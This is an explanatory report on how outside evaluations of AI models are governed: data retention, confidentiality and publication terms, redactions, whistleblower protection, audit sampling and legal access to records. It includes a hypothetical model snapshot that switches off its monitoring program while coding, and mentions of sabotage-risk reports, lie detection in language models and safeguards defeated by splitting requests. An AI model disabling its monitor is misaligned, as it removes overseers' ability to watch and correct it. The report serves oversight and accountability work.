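In the hypothetical uplift study, participants would reach the model through the evaluator's software, which would save every message and reply. The evaluator would therefore hold the main copy of all 300 transcripts. The developer would agree to zero data retention except for billing records, which would contain only the participant's code, the time and the amount of text in each session. Each evening, the evaluator would send a hash of the updated index to the developer, the laboratory and the funder.

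The evaluator would also deposit an encrypted copy with an escrow holder, such as a university archive with no other role in the study. The laboratory would hold spare keys, so a successor could open the files if the evaluator closed. Each transcript would have its own key. If a participant withdrew after all ten sessions, the evaluator and the laboratory would destroy the keys to those ten transcripts and delete the main copies, without affecting the rest of the archive.

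Once the scores were final, the developer would receive the coded transcripts it was licensed to study, except for passages that revealed procedures the evaluator planned to reuse. The developer would delete its copy after a year, or delete a participant's data sooner if that participant had a legal right to erasure.

The evaluator would keep its own working notes, and the laboratory would keep its notebooks and grading sheets. If the developer let the evaluator read confidential documents in a controlled room, the evaluator would write its notes on them separately. The developer would check those notes for secrets before the evaluator took a copy away. The escrow holder would keep the unedited version in a sealed file and release it only if a dispute arose.

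The evaluator and the laboratory would keep the transcripts, notes and grading sheets for seven years after the report, or longer if the developer still cited the result. One year after the report, the laboratory would delete the list linking participants' codes to their names. That list is the best evidence that sixty real people took part, so the university's ethics office would first compare it with the signed consent forms and record the number of participants it found.

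## What stays confidential and who approves publication

An evaluator can hold every transcript from a test and still have no right to disclose their contents. Its contract may require it to keep some information confidential, and may also require the developer's approval before it publishes anything. OpenAI's published contract excerpts contain both kinds of term.

### What OpenAI's excerpts make confidential

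OpenAI requires a supplier to keep secret the terms of the agreement, the supplier's own work product, and anything it learns about OpenAI while doing the work, including OpenAI's finances, customers, technology and research. The excerpt does not require OpenAI to mark documents as confidential, so even a remark that an evaluator hears in a meeting could be confidential.

Because work product is on the list, the evaluator has to keep its own findings secret, even if it designed the test and OpenAI has never seen the analysis. The contract terms are also secret. An evaluator can presumably discuss any terms OpenAI has published, but confirming that it agreed to them might be a breach. It may therefore be unable to tell readers that OpenAI could have blocked its report.

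The publication clause also covers the outputs of "Non-Public Models", which are models, including "versions and snapshots", that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the date the evaluator proposes to publish. A snapshot is a copy of a model saved at one point in its development. Evaluators often test a snapshot that differs from the final product, and on a literal reading those results stay confidential after the product launches. Even if the snapshot and the product are identical, the supplier definition still covers the work product, so the launch doesn't clearly end the confidentiality of the results.

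A supplier may disclose information that becomes public through no fault of the supplier, that the supplier can show it already had, or that it receives from someone entitled to share it. An evaluator could keep dated hashes of its test material to help prove what it had before the contract began.

The excerpt written for a "Researcher" is more permissive. It lets researchers include results from a generally available model in a non-commercial publication without approval. It also exempts information the recipient developed independently, but only if the people who developed it had no access to OpenAI's secrets. A small evaluator whose whole team worked on the test could not use that exemption.

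Under the same excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends two years after disclosure. The period runs separately for each item, so a researcher who received one document in March 2026 and another in June 2026 could discuss the first from March 2028 and the second from June 2028. It is less clear when OpenAI "discloses" a reply that the researcher obtained by prompting the model, though the natural reading seems to be the date of the run.

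The two-year limit does not cover trade secrets, which the researcher must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. The limit could therefore free little information for publication, because what a researcher most wants to publish may also be valuable to competitors. A researcher who guesses wrongly about whether something is a trade secret could be sued. The contract could remove the guesswork by requiring the developer to list, after two years, the items it still considers trade secrets.

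### A fault in a version nobody releases

Suppose an evaluator tests a snapshot in January 2027 and finds that the model, when writing software, sometimes switches off the program that monitors it. The developer discards the snapshot, fixes the problem and releases a corrected model in April. The evaluator wants to publish its finding in May.

Under the supplier wording, the snapshot is still non-public in May, so the evaluator needs written approval. None of the exceptions applies, because the evaluator learned about the fault only from the test. If a newspaper obtained the story independently, the evaluator could discuss what the newspaper had printed but not the rest of the transcripts.

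The evaluator could look for the same fault in the released model. If it found it, it could publish the new result without approval under the researcher wording, but would need approval under the supplier wording, at least for work done under the contract. If the fault was gone, the evaluator might get approval for a report that the released model passed. That report would be true, but readers would not learn that an earlier version had failed.

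Under the researcher wording, the two-year limit would expire in January 2029 unless the fault was a trade secret. The developer could argue that it was, because competitors could save money by learning which training method caused it, and US trade-secret law can protect knowledge of what does not work. This argument better supports hiding the training method than hiding the fact that a snapshot disabled its monitor. In any case, the developer may have replaced the model several times by 2029.

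The developer could also object that reporting alarming behaviour from a discarded version would mislead the public. The evaluator can answer this by explaining that the developer fixed the fault. The finding still matters, because the developer's staff may have used the discarded version, and the released model may share most of its training. A contract could allow the evaluator to publish a general description of any serious fault 90 days after reporting it to the developer, whether or not the developer releases that version.

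### Why OpenAI reviews reports, and what it can refuse

OpenAI says it reviews and approves publications "to ensure both confidentiality and factual accuracy", but the contract gives it more power than this purpose requires. The evaluator must submit its work for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". The clause doesn't list acceptable reasons for refusal. It also sets no deadline, so the company can stop a report by not replying. Because the approval requirement is separate from the ban on disclosing confidential information, OpenAI could refuse a paper that contained no secrets and no errors.

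A court might expect the developer to use this power in good faith, but the evaluator would have to sue the developer, whose next model it hopes to test.

OpenAI names three reports that evaluators published after its review: METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1, and one on GPT-5 by the security company Irregular. OpenAI evidently approves substantial independent reports, but the list doesn't show how many others OpenAI refused or changed, or what evaluators left out because they expected an objection.

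If confidentiality and accuracy are the only purposes, OpenAI would lose little by writing them into the clause. The clause would need to define "accuracy", because a developer and an evaluator can agree on every number and disagree about how to interpret them. It could give the developer a right to correct factual errors and to publish its own response to the evaluator's interpretation.

### Approval, redaction requests and editorial control

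Anthropic gives different publication rights to different evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that the company has three levels of outside evaluator. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator at the highest level, and six of its researchers have access similar to that of Anthropic's staff.

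The evaluators with the most access therefore also have the most freedom to publish. Anthropic may reserve both for organisations it trusts, but this is odd if approval is meant to protect secrets, because evaluators doing a narrow review see fewer of them.

In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer a limited time to identify factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluator keeps control of the report. They also describe an "exit clause", under which the developer can block the findings but the public still learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. The clause might persuade a reluctant developer to take part, but they recommend guaranteeing that developers cannot block findings.

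| Arrangement | Who decides what to remove | If the developer does not reply | Can the developer block the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer approval | The developer | The report waits | Yes |
| Approval with an exit clause | The developer | Depends on the contract | Yes, but not the news that an assessment took place |
| Time-limited redaction requests | The developer within agreed categories, otherwise the evaluator | The evaluator publishes after the deadline | No, though it could remove much of the evidence |
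| Full editorial control | The evaluator, after hearing the developer | The evaluator publishes | No, unless it persuades a court |

Evaluators sometimes claim editorial control while accepting redactions. This is consistent if the developer can remove secrets but cannot rewrite sentences or change conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval. That four competitors agreed to this is good evidence that developers don't always require a veto over publication in order to cooperate.

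Giving the evaluator full editorial control is also risky, because it may not recognise a valuable secret and cannot retract it after publication. The best default seems to be giving the developer a limited time to request changes in agreed categories, provided that the evaluator can publish when the time is up. The deadline should also account for the launch date. Thirty days is reasonable for checking a long report, but if the developer launches the model on the tenth day, customers will start using it before they can read the findings.

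### The AEF-1 standard in practice

SecureBio developed the AEF-1 standard with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. It groups its own rules under five of the standard's topics: access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. These rules are how SecureBio meets the standard, and other members' rules could differ.

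SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports. It shows each report to the developer before publication so the developer can identify confidential business information for redaction. The developer has no authority to redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding.

SecureBio withholds protected intellectual property and "infohazardous" material, meaning information that could help someone cause serious harm. To identify infohazardous material, it uses the BioTIER refusal set, consults people from universities, civil society and government, or does both. It states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

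The rules also cover omissions caused by poor access rather than redaction. SecureBio reports which versions of the model it tested and when it had access, and says so if it could not test the model adequately. When disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report alongside the developer's to prevent its findings from being taken out of context. It also publishes corrections.

SecureBio's rules are hard to reconcile with Infobae's account of Anthropic's lowest level of evaluator. If Anthropic must approve publication, it could block a report even though SecureBio controls the wording. The rules forbid redactions that hide bad results, but they don't expressly rule out a veto over the whole report. An evaluator could close this gap by promising to disclose every assessment it carries out, including any it could not publish.

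The forum has set minimum conditions for embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues cite the forum in support of full editorial control, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and a ban on both significant commercial ties and payments that depend on the findings.

### The categories Amodei proposed

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would host evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says their job is to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether its models and training methods are safe. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) quotes his promise that they could publish without editorial control by Anthropic, and that the company could not delete findings merely because they were unfavourable.

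As Charnock and colleagues summarise the essay, Anthropic could redact information in four categories:

- security-sensitive information;
- legally privileged information, such as advice from the company's lawyers;
- commercially sensitive information;
- confidential information belonging to third parties, such as customers.

Commercial sensitivity is by far the broadest of these. It could cover how much computing power the company uses, how quickly its models are improving, or how often a safeguard fails. Almost any bad result could affect sales, so the separate rule protecting unfavourable findings is essential. The parties could still disagree about a passage that is both unfavourable and useful to a competitor.

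Anthropic announced its terms with METR in October. Infobae reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Press accounts disagree about how Anthropic restricts customer data, privileged information and details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic can ask METR to remove this material, while Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff may not share it with METR at all. Infobae's version is more likely to be right because it quotes the company's announcement directly, whereas UA.News relies on a report by TechCrunch. If so, METR may never see the material and so could not judge whether its absence matters.

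A developer may want to remove a lot from an evaluator's report. In November, METR published a report on how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. "We redacted a lot", wrote Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, in a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but explained that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other companies a roadmap for going faster.

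METR still published its main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. McCandlish described the project as separate from the embedded programme, so the October rules may not have applied to it.

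His argument about a roadmap is serious. If the report had explained which methods speed up AI research, competitors could have copied them, increasing the risk that METR was trying to measure. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial position. An outsider cannot tell which reason justified a particular redaction, so it would help to label each one with its reason.

Legislators may eventually define these categories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes making embedded evaluators part of a law on frontier AI. Such a law would also apply to developers that had not volunteered, and they would have more reason to exploit a vague category.

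### Separating secrets from embarrassment

Developers have good reasons to keep some information confidential. They can share more with an evaluator if they know it will not be made public, and readers benefit from conclusions based on better information. The reasons for confidentiality and the amount an evaluator can safely publish depend on the kind of information.

| Kind of information | Example | Why withhold it | What the evaluator can publish |
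|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | A training method behind a new ability | Competitors could copy it | The ability, and how the evaluator measured it |
| Security detail | A prompt that defeats a safeguard | Attackers could use it | How often the attack worked |
| Hazardous information | Instructions for making a virus more dangerous | Readers could misuse it | How the evaluator built and checked the test |
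| Personal data | A participant's employment history | It could identify them | Group averages |
| Embarrassing finding | A safeguard failed in 12 of 40 attempts | The developer would prefer that nobody knew | The whole finding |

Some of this information needs to stay secret longer than the rest. A trade secret loses its value when competitors catch up. Details of a security weakness become less sensitive once the developer has fixed it, although a prompt that exploited it may still work on other companies' models. Instructions for making a dangerous virus may never be safe to publish, even if the developer and the evaluator both agree to release them. An independent biosecurity specialist is better placed to decide whether to publish them, and can also stop a developer from labelling an ordinary bad result as hazardous.

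ISED recommends matching the level of detail to the reader. The public should get enough information to understand the result. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls, and developers may need full details to fix their models. For example, an evaluator that finds a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) could send the method to the developer or a government institute and publish only a general description. If the test questions are dangerous, the evaluator can explain how it created and validated them, and perhaps provide harmless artificial examples.

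A developer that wants information removed from a report is probably just avoiding embarrassment if it would leave the same kind of information in a favourable one. For example, a developer that advertises its safeguard's success rate cannot plausibly treat the failure rate as a secret.

Many passages contain more than one kind of information. For example, a draft might report that a safeguard failed in 12 of 40 attempts when testers spread a dangerous request over several messages. The failure rate is embarrassing to the developer, but only the description of the attack is a security detail, so the evaluator can remove the description and keep the rate. Contracts should require this approach, since otherwise the developer could cite one sensitive phrase as a reason to delete a whole paragraph.

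### Saying whether redactions matter

Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the missing passages would change their minds. A materiality statement gives them the opinion of someone who has read the passages. Anthropic (2025) redacted its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, removing text that could increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. METR (2025) saw drafts with and without the redactions, and discussed the redactions in its review of the report.

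The word "material" is ambiguous, though. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model makes the developer's researchers 40 per cent faster, and the developer removes all the measurements behind this figure. The evaluator could truthfully write that the redactions do not change its conclusion, because the measurements support it, yet the reader would have no evidence to check. The evaluator's statement should therefore cover both whether the redacted text would change the conclusion and whether the remaining evidence is enough to support it.

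The evaluator should also mark every omission, giving the reason and approximate length, so that readers know text is missing and can question its removal. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* omitted some supporting context without publicly marking each omission.

Readers also benefit from knowing whether the missing evidence makes the model look more or less dangerous. The developer may object that saying so would reveal the secret, especially if the evaluator has removed only one number. The evaluator could then make one statement covering all the redactions.

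A materiality statement is itself a publication, so a developer with approval rights could block it. The contract needs to guarantee the evaluator's right to make one, particularly if the developer has broad redaction powers, as OpenAI did over METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

### Courts, whistleblowers and legal protection

Anyone bound by confidentiality terms must still disclose information when a court orders it. OpenAI's researcher excerpt allows disclosures required by law or a court order, but the researcher must try to limit what becomes public, seek confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar procedures, including notice to the developer where the law permits.

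Developers have another reason for caution. Charnock and colleagues note that once a developer has shared incident reports and board minutes with an evaluator, a court may be able to order their disclosure. Sharing a lawyer's advice can also weaken its legal protection, which helps explain why Anthropic treats privileged documents separately.

An exception for compelled disclosure does not cover an evaluator who voluntarily warns a regulator. US federal law protects individuals who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger at the developer they work for, but an outside evaluator's staff work for a different employer. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act and protects people who work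 for contractors and suppliers.

Existing whistleblowing protections could leave out the cases that most worry evaluators, because a dangerous fault in an unreleased model may not break any law. Charnock and colleagues want contracts to preserve existing whistleblowing rights and add exceptions to confidentiality, so that individual evaluators can report reasonable concerns about serious safety risks to the relevant authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own organisation. They acknowledge that this could increase developers' liability and that defining which concerns qualify would be difficult.

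Under the same proposals, evaluators would usually report a serious problem first to a senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board if that employee did not deal with it. In exceptional cases, they could send a largely unredacted report to a government body alone, so that the government could act on evidence too sensitive to publish.

Evaluators also need protection for the testing itself, because trying to defeat a model's safeguards often breaks its terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of seven major developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Researchers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish people for testing models in good faith.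 Developers may have changed their policies since then.

A contract gives an evaluator permission to run the tests it lists. The evaluator may still lack permission to follow up a finding on the public product through an ordinary account, where the ordinary terms apply. A good safe harbour would cover this follow-up work and protect the evaluator from lawsuits and from losing its account. Developers could reasonably limit it to agreed methods, so that it does not protect someone who steals data during a test. They cannot make promises on behalf of a prosecutor, or of another company whose systems the test affects.

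### The report in the invented study

In the hypothetical uplift study, the evaluator would control the report's wording and conclusions. It would send the draft to the developer, the laboratory and the funder on the same day. The developer would have 30 days to point out factual errors and to request redactions of trade secrets, security details or other people's confidential information. The developer would have to give a reason for each request. If the evaluator disagreed, a neutral lawyer whom both had chosen in advance would decide within 14 days, so the developer could delay publication by at most 44 days.

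A biosecurity specialist, independent of both the developer and the evaluator, would check the draft for hazardous information. The evaluator would have to accept the specialist's decision. The laboratory would check the account of its methods and remove anything that might identify a participant.

Suppose the draft reports that 19 of the 30 people using the model completed the hardest procedure, compared with 11 of the 30 using internet search. The developer asks the evaluator to remove a description of the model's safeguards, the name of the procedure, and the figure of 19. The evaluator would remove the safeguards description because it is a security detail. The specialist might decide to replace the procedure's name with a general term, because a malicious reader could learn from it which skills the model teaches best. The figure would stay. The evaluator would mark both redactions and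 explain that readers could still check the comparison between the groups but could not judge for themselves how closely the procedure resembled dangerous work.

The grant and the service contract would contain the same publication rules, so the evaluator could keep its promises to both the funder and the developer. The report would appear within six months of the last session, even if the developer never released the model. The developer could publish a response at the same time, giving it a fair chance to defend its reputation without changing the findings.

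The laboratory's staff would be co-authors, and they could use anything already in the report in their separate academic paper without a second review. If the study revealed an urgent danger, the evaluator would tell the developer immediately and could also inform a government AI institute before the report was ready. The contract would protect anyone who did so in good faith, including the university's graders.

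## Who may examine the records behind a result

A reader can check the arithmetic in an evaluation report but usually has to trust that the transcripts behind it are genuine and complete. An independent party can check the transcripts for the reader if the contract or the law allows it. People use "audit" for anything from a careful reading of the report to an inspection of the developer's servers, so a contract that grants "audit rights" without defining them leaves unclear what the auditor may examine.

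### Four depths of checking

An examiner can read the report's evidence, rescore the transcripts, rerun the tests, or trace the records back to the computers and people that produced them.

| Check | Records the examiner needs | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the evidence | The report, its methods and any sample transcripts | Wrong arithmetic, missing results, conclusions that go beyond the evidence | Faults in the records behind the report |
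| Rescoring | Every transcript, the index of runs, the answer key and the scoring rules | Marking mistakes, shortcuts counted as successes, unexplained exclusions | Convincing fabrications |
| Rerunning | The test material, the same model version and settings, and computing credits | Lucky or cherry-picked runs, undisclosed settings | Faults in the test, which the rerun repeats |
| Tracing | Server logs, billing records, deployment records and interviews with staff | Invented or altered transcripts, missing runs, the wrong model version | Deception by someone who controls the logs |

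Many reports disclose too little for even a careful reader to assess them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on advanced models from 0 to 2 for how fully they disclosed nine kinds of information. The overall average was 0.86. Reports averaged 1.25 on what the test covered, but only 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 on who chose and paid the evaluators. Some of the 20 were developers' papers about their own tests, which partly explains the 0.15. The newest report dates from February 2025, so reporting may have improved since.

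Rescoring can change a result substantially, as METR found when it removed shortcuts from its GPT-5.4 estimate. The examiner needs the index as well as the transcripts to spot missing runs.

Rerunning a test rarely produces the same score. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, then 53 when the examiner repeats the test. The standard error of the difference is up to 7 points, so chance could easily explain the drop. The examiner also needs the same version of the model, which the developer may have replaced. In their paper on model access, Charnock and colleagues say that continued access to the old version is important for independent replication and stops developers from reporting only their best runs.

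An examiner can establish that a run took place only by tracing it between records. The examiner can look for a session in the developer's billing records that matches a transcript, which would expose an invented run. A careful examiner also checks that each billed session has a transcript, to catch runs that the evaluator left out.

A deeper check does not replace the others. If the answer key is wrong, an examiner could rerun the test on the right model, trace every record and still confirm a wrong score.

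### How many transcripts to check

Examiners rarely have time to read every transcript closely, so they take a sample. If a fraction $p$ of the transcripts is false and the examiner picks $n$ at random, the probability of picking at least one false transcript is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 7 per cent of the transcripts are false, an examiner who checks 42 at random has a probability of $1-0.93^{42}\approx 0.95$ of finding at least one false transcript. If only 1 per cent are false, the examiner needs to check 299 for the same chance. Dividing three by the suspected rate, written as a fraction, gives roughly the sample size needed for a 95 per cent chance.

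The formula assumes a very large supply of transcripts. In a study with only 300, each genuine transcript the examiner reads raises the proportion of false ones among the rest. The examiner would need to read 39 transcripts if 21 of the 300 were false (7 per cent), and 189 if 3 were false (1 per cent).

Three other assumptions matter more in practice. The set has to be complete, because sampling cannot find a transcript that the evaluator has removed. The choice has to be random, so the examiner should draw the transcript numbers without the evaluator's involvement, after the evaluator has fixed the index. The examiner also has to recognise a false transcript on reading it. An examiner who recognises only half of the false transcripts would need to read 85 transcripts instead of 42.

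If all 42 are genuine, the examiner has good evidence that fewer than about 7 per cent of the transcripts in the set are false. This is much weaker evidence that none are false, and a few false transcripts could change a close result. The examiner should therefore also read the runs that matter most, such as those the evaluator excluded, but keep them separate from the random sample because they can't be used to estimate the overall rate of false transcripts.

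### How much access an audit needs

An examiner's chance of recognising a false record depends partly on how much of the model's internal working the record contains. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by training small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varying how much of the model's internal working each probe could see, how many queries it could use, and how large it was.

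In one task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Probes given only the model's final prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries they had. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their score rose by 0.08 on average when they also had the raw number behind the prediction. Access to the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

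The models in this task were tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the researchers chose substitutes that were hard to spot. A long transcript from a language model would probably contain more clues. Even so, the result suggests that reading final answers may not reliably reveal falsified records.

Internal access mattered much less for estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, because the model's outputs already contained most of the necessary information. Extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while extra access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

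The last task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 transcripts but no internal access, the probes scored 0.90. With access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92 on 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. An evaluator that cannot get internal access might therefore recover much of the benefit by negotiating for more transcripts. However, the probes were trained on lies that the models were told to tell. On other kinds of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and more access sometimes made the results worse.

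Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together, based on the audit's purpose. This is sensible, and it lets the parties negotiate over the other two when the developer refuses one. However, their experiments did not cover logs, internal documents or interviews, which an examiner mostly relies on to trace a result.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

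Contracts and reports also need a way to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a whole company. It estimates the costs "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Access and duration | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to several model versions and a few internal documents, usually for some weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in documentation | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
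| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of training and testing logs, and staff interviews, for months | Cherry-picked results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything, for years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
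| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident logs, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, it described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

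The higher levels are meant to prevent "abstraction errors", in which an auditor misjudges a company as a whole despite being right about one part of it. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a developer's main product has good safeguards, while the company's staff use a version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. An auditor may also test one configuration just before the developer changes a filter or gives the model a new tool.

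The levels correspond only loosely to the four depths of checking. At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests and takes most of the developer's statements on trust. At AAL-2, it reruns a sample of the developer's tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. Systematic tracing begins only at AAL-3.

A level is also a poor guide to whether anyone can check the auditor. An AAL-1 evaluation whose transcripts are open to inspection could be easier to verify than an AAL-2 audit whose records nobody else may see. In the paper's scheme, an outside body that can inspect the audit itself first appears at AAL-3. Such a body would be useful even at AAL-1, because sampling an evaluator's transcripts takes little work compared with the evaluation.

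### Writing an audit clause

The contract excerpts OpenAI has published cover secrecy, publication and use of the work, but include no audit right for either side.

The clause should first name the examiner, or a way of choosing one. If the developer's own staff examined the records, they would learn the test questions, and a rival evaluator might learn the developer's secrets. An independent specialist who signs a confidentiality agreement is safer, as long as neither side can reject every candidate.

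The audit clause also needs to specify when an audit can happen. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues distinguish reviews held at the developer's discretion, at regular intervals, after a particular event, or unannounced. An audit clause could combine a routine check of every published result with extra checks after an event, such as a correction or a conflicting result from another evaluator. A clause that required proof of wrongdoing before an audit would be almost useless, because the proof is likely to be in the records.

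Advance notice gives the holder time to find the files and protect other clients' secrets, but it also gives a dishonest holder time to alter or delete records. Two weeks' notice is probably harmless if other parties already have hashes of the index. The holder should be required to preserve records from the day of the request, however long the notice period.

The scope should list the records by name, including abandoned runs, earlier versions of the scoring code and access logs. It should exclude things the examiner doesn't need, such as model weights or work for other clients. For requests the list does not cover, the parties could borrow a rule that Charnock and colleagues propose for embedded evaluators. The developer would provide the information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, and would have to give that reason.

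Whether the examiner may copy records is often the hardest term to agree on. An examiner who can take nothing away cannot defend a critical finding later, but every copy increases the risk of a leak. One compromise is to let the examiner read sensitive transcripts on the holder's machines and take away notes, recalculated scores and hashes.

Commercial contracts often make the party requesting an audit pay for it unless the audit finds an error above an agreed size, and evaluators could adopt the same rule. A small research group could not afford an audit if the requester always paid, but a hostile party could overwhelm the holder of the records with requests if the holder always paid.

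Disputes need a deadline and a neutral person to decide them, since a developer could otherwise argue about the audit's scope until its model was obsolete. The clause should also specify the consequences of an error. The evaluator might have to correct the report and tell people who relied on it, and whoever caused the error could pay for a repeat test. The confidentiality clause has to explicitly allow the examiner to disclose that a party refused the audit.

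### Checking the developer and the evaluator

An audit clause should cover both sides' records, because either side could cause a false result. An evaluator may want to confirm that the developer supplied the agreed model version, kept the safeguards on or off as promised, and stored no prompts. An examiner can review the deployment logs and retention settings without seeing how the developer trained the model.

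It is harder to check whether the developer trained on the test material. The examiner could search the training data on the developer's own computers for exact questions or canary strings, and report only the number of matches. This search would find careless copying but miss a good paraphrase.

The developer may want to confirm that the evaluator kept secrets secure, stayed within the agreed limits and reported genuine transcripts. This matters most under zero data retention, when the developer has no copy of the transcripts. Even then, the developer should not see unpublished questions. Instead, the examiner can compare the transcripts with the billing records and tell the developer whether they match.

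Either side could misuse these rights. A developer unhappy with a report might demand repeated checks, and an evaluator might use a complaint about model versions to look for confidential training details. Limits on the frequency and scope of checks would prevent most of this.

### What financial audits and clinical trials can teach

Financial auditing has an established way to check auditors' work. US standards require working papers clear enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what the team did and why. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) choose particular audits and read the papers. They inspect a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and otherwise at least every three years. Investors never see the working papers but still benefit from the inspections.

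*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar non-profit body for AI auditors. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could discipline auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation. AI evaluators have no equivalent inspector yet, though California's new designation for verification organisations might develop into one.

In a clinical trial, the hospital reports each patient's results to the drug company that sponsors the trial. The company's monitors can check those results against the source data, which is the original hospital chart or laboratory printout. Regulators and ethics committees can also see the source data, and patients learn this from the consent form before they take part. Human uplift studies could use the same arrangement almost unchanged for their grading sheets and participant records.

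Financial auditors and clinical trial inspectors can check a company's records against outside sources, which AI evaluators often lack. An accountant can ask a bank to confirm a balance. A trial inspector can compare trial data with hospital charts, which doctors keep to treat patients and the drug company does not control. When an evaluator tests an unreleased model through an API, often only the developer can confirm which version produced the responses.

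Accountants also have detailed rules for questions such as when a company may count a sale as revenue, while AI evaluators are still working out how to measure many risks. An inspector could confirm that an evaluator followed its own protocol and still not know whether the protocol was any good. Finally, drug companies have a strong reason to accept inspections because they need a regulator's approval before they can sell a drug, whereas AI developers can usually release a model without approval.

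### Who has a legal right to look

Without an audit clause, an outsider needs another legal right to see the records. Which records can be seen depends on the right, and many such rights don't cover the transcripts.

| Who is looking | What they can examine | Does this include evaluation transcripts? |
|---|---|---|
| A US agency that awarded a grant | Any records relevant to the grant, and the staff who can explain them | Yes, if the recipient or a subrecipient holds them |
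| The European Commission | The developer's documents, and the model itself | Probably, if the developer holds them |
| An Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Material needed to judge the developer's compliance | Possibly, as evidence of compliance |
| An auditor under the White House accord | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Only if the developer agrees |

US federal agencies have the broadest right to examine records. Section 200.337 of the grant rules gives the agency, its inspector general and Congress's auditors access to any record relevant to the grant, for as long as the recipient keeps it. They can also interview the recipient's staff. The rule also covers organisations that receive part of the grant from the main recipient, but not a developer that only supplies the model.

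An organisation that spends $1 million or more of federal awards in a year also needs a "single audit", which covers its accounts and its compliance with grant conditions but not whether it scored transcripts correctly. A private charity that funds an evaluation has no similar legal right to examine records, so it depends on the terms of its grant agreement.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide documents and other information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the Commission can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or by other means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse, up to a maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These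 powers apply to the developer, so the Commission may have no direct way to demand transcripts that only an outside evaluator holds.

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the word. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels, ranging from black-box access with minimal information to full access with comprehensive information. They think the lowest level could suit a minor update and the highest could suit a model with much greater abilities. Such access would help evaluators run the original test, but it would not entitle anyone else to check their records afterwards.

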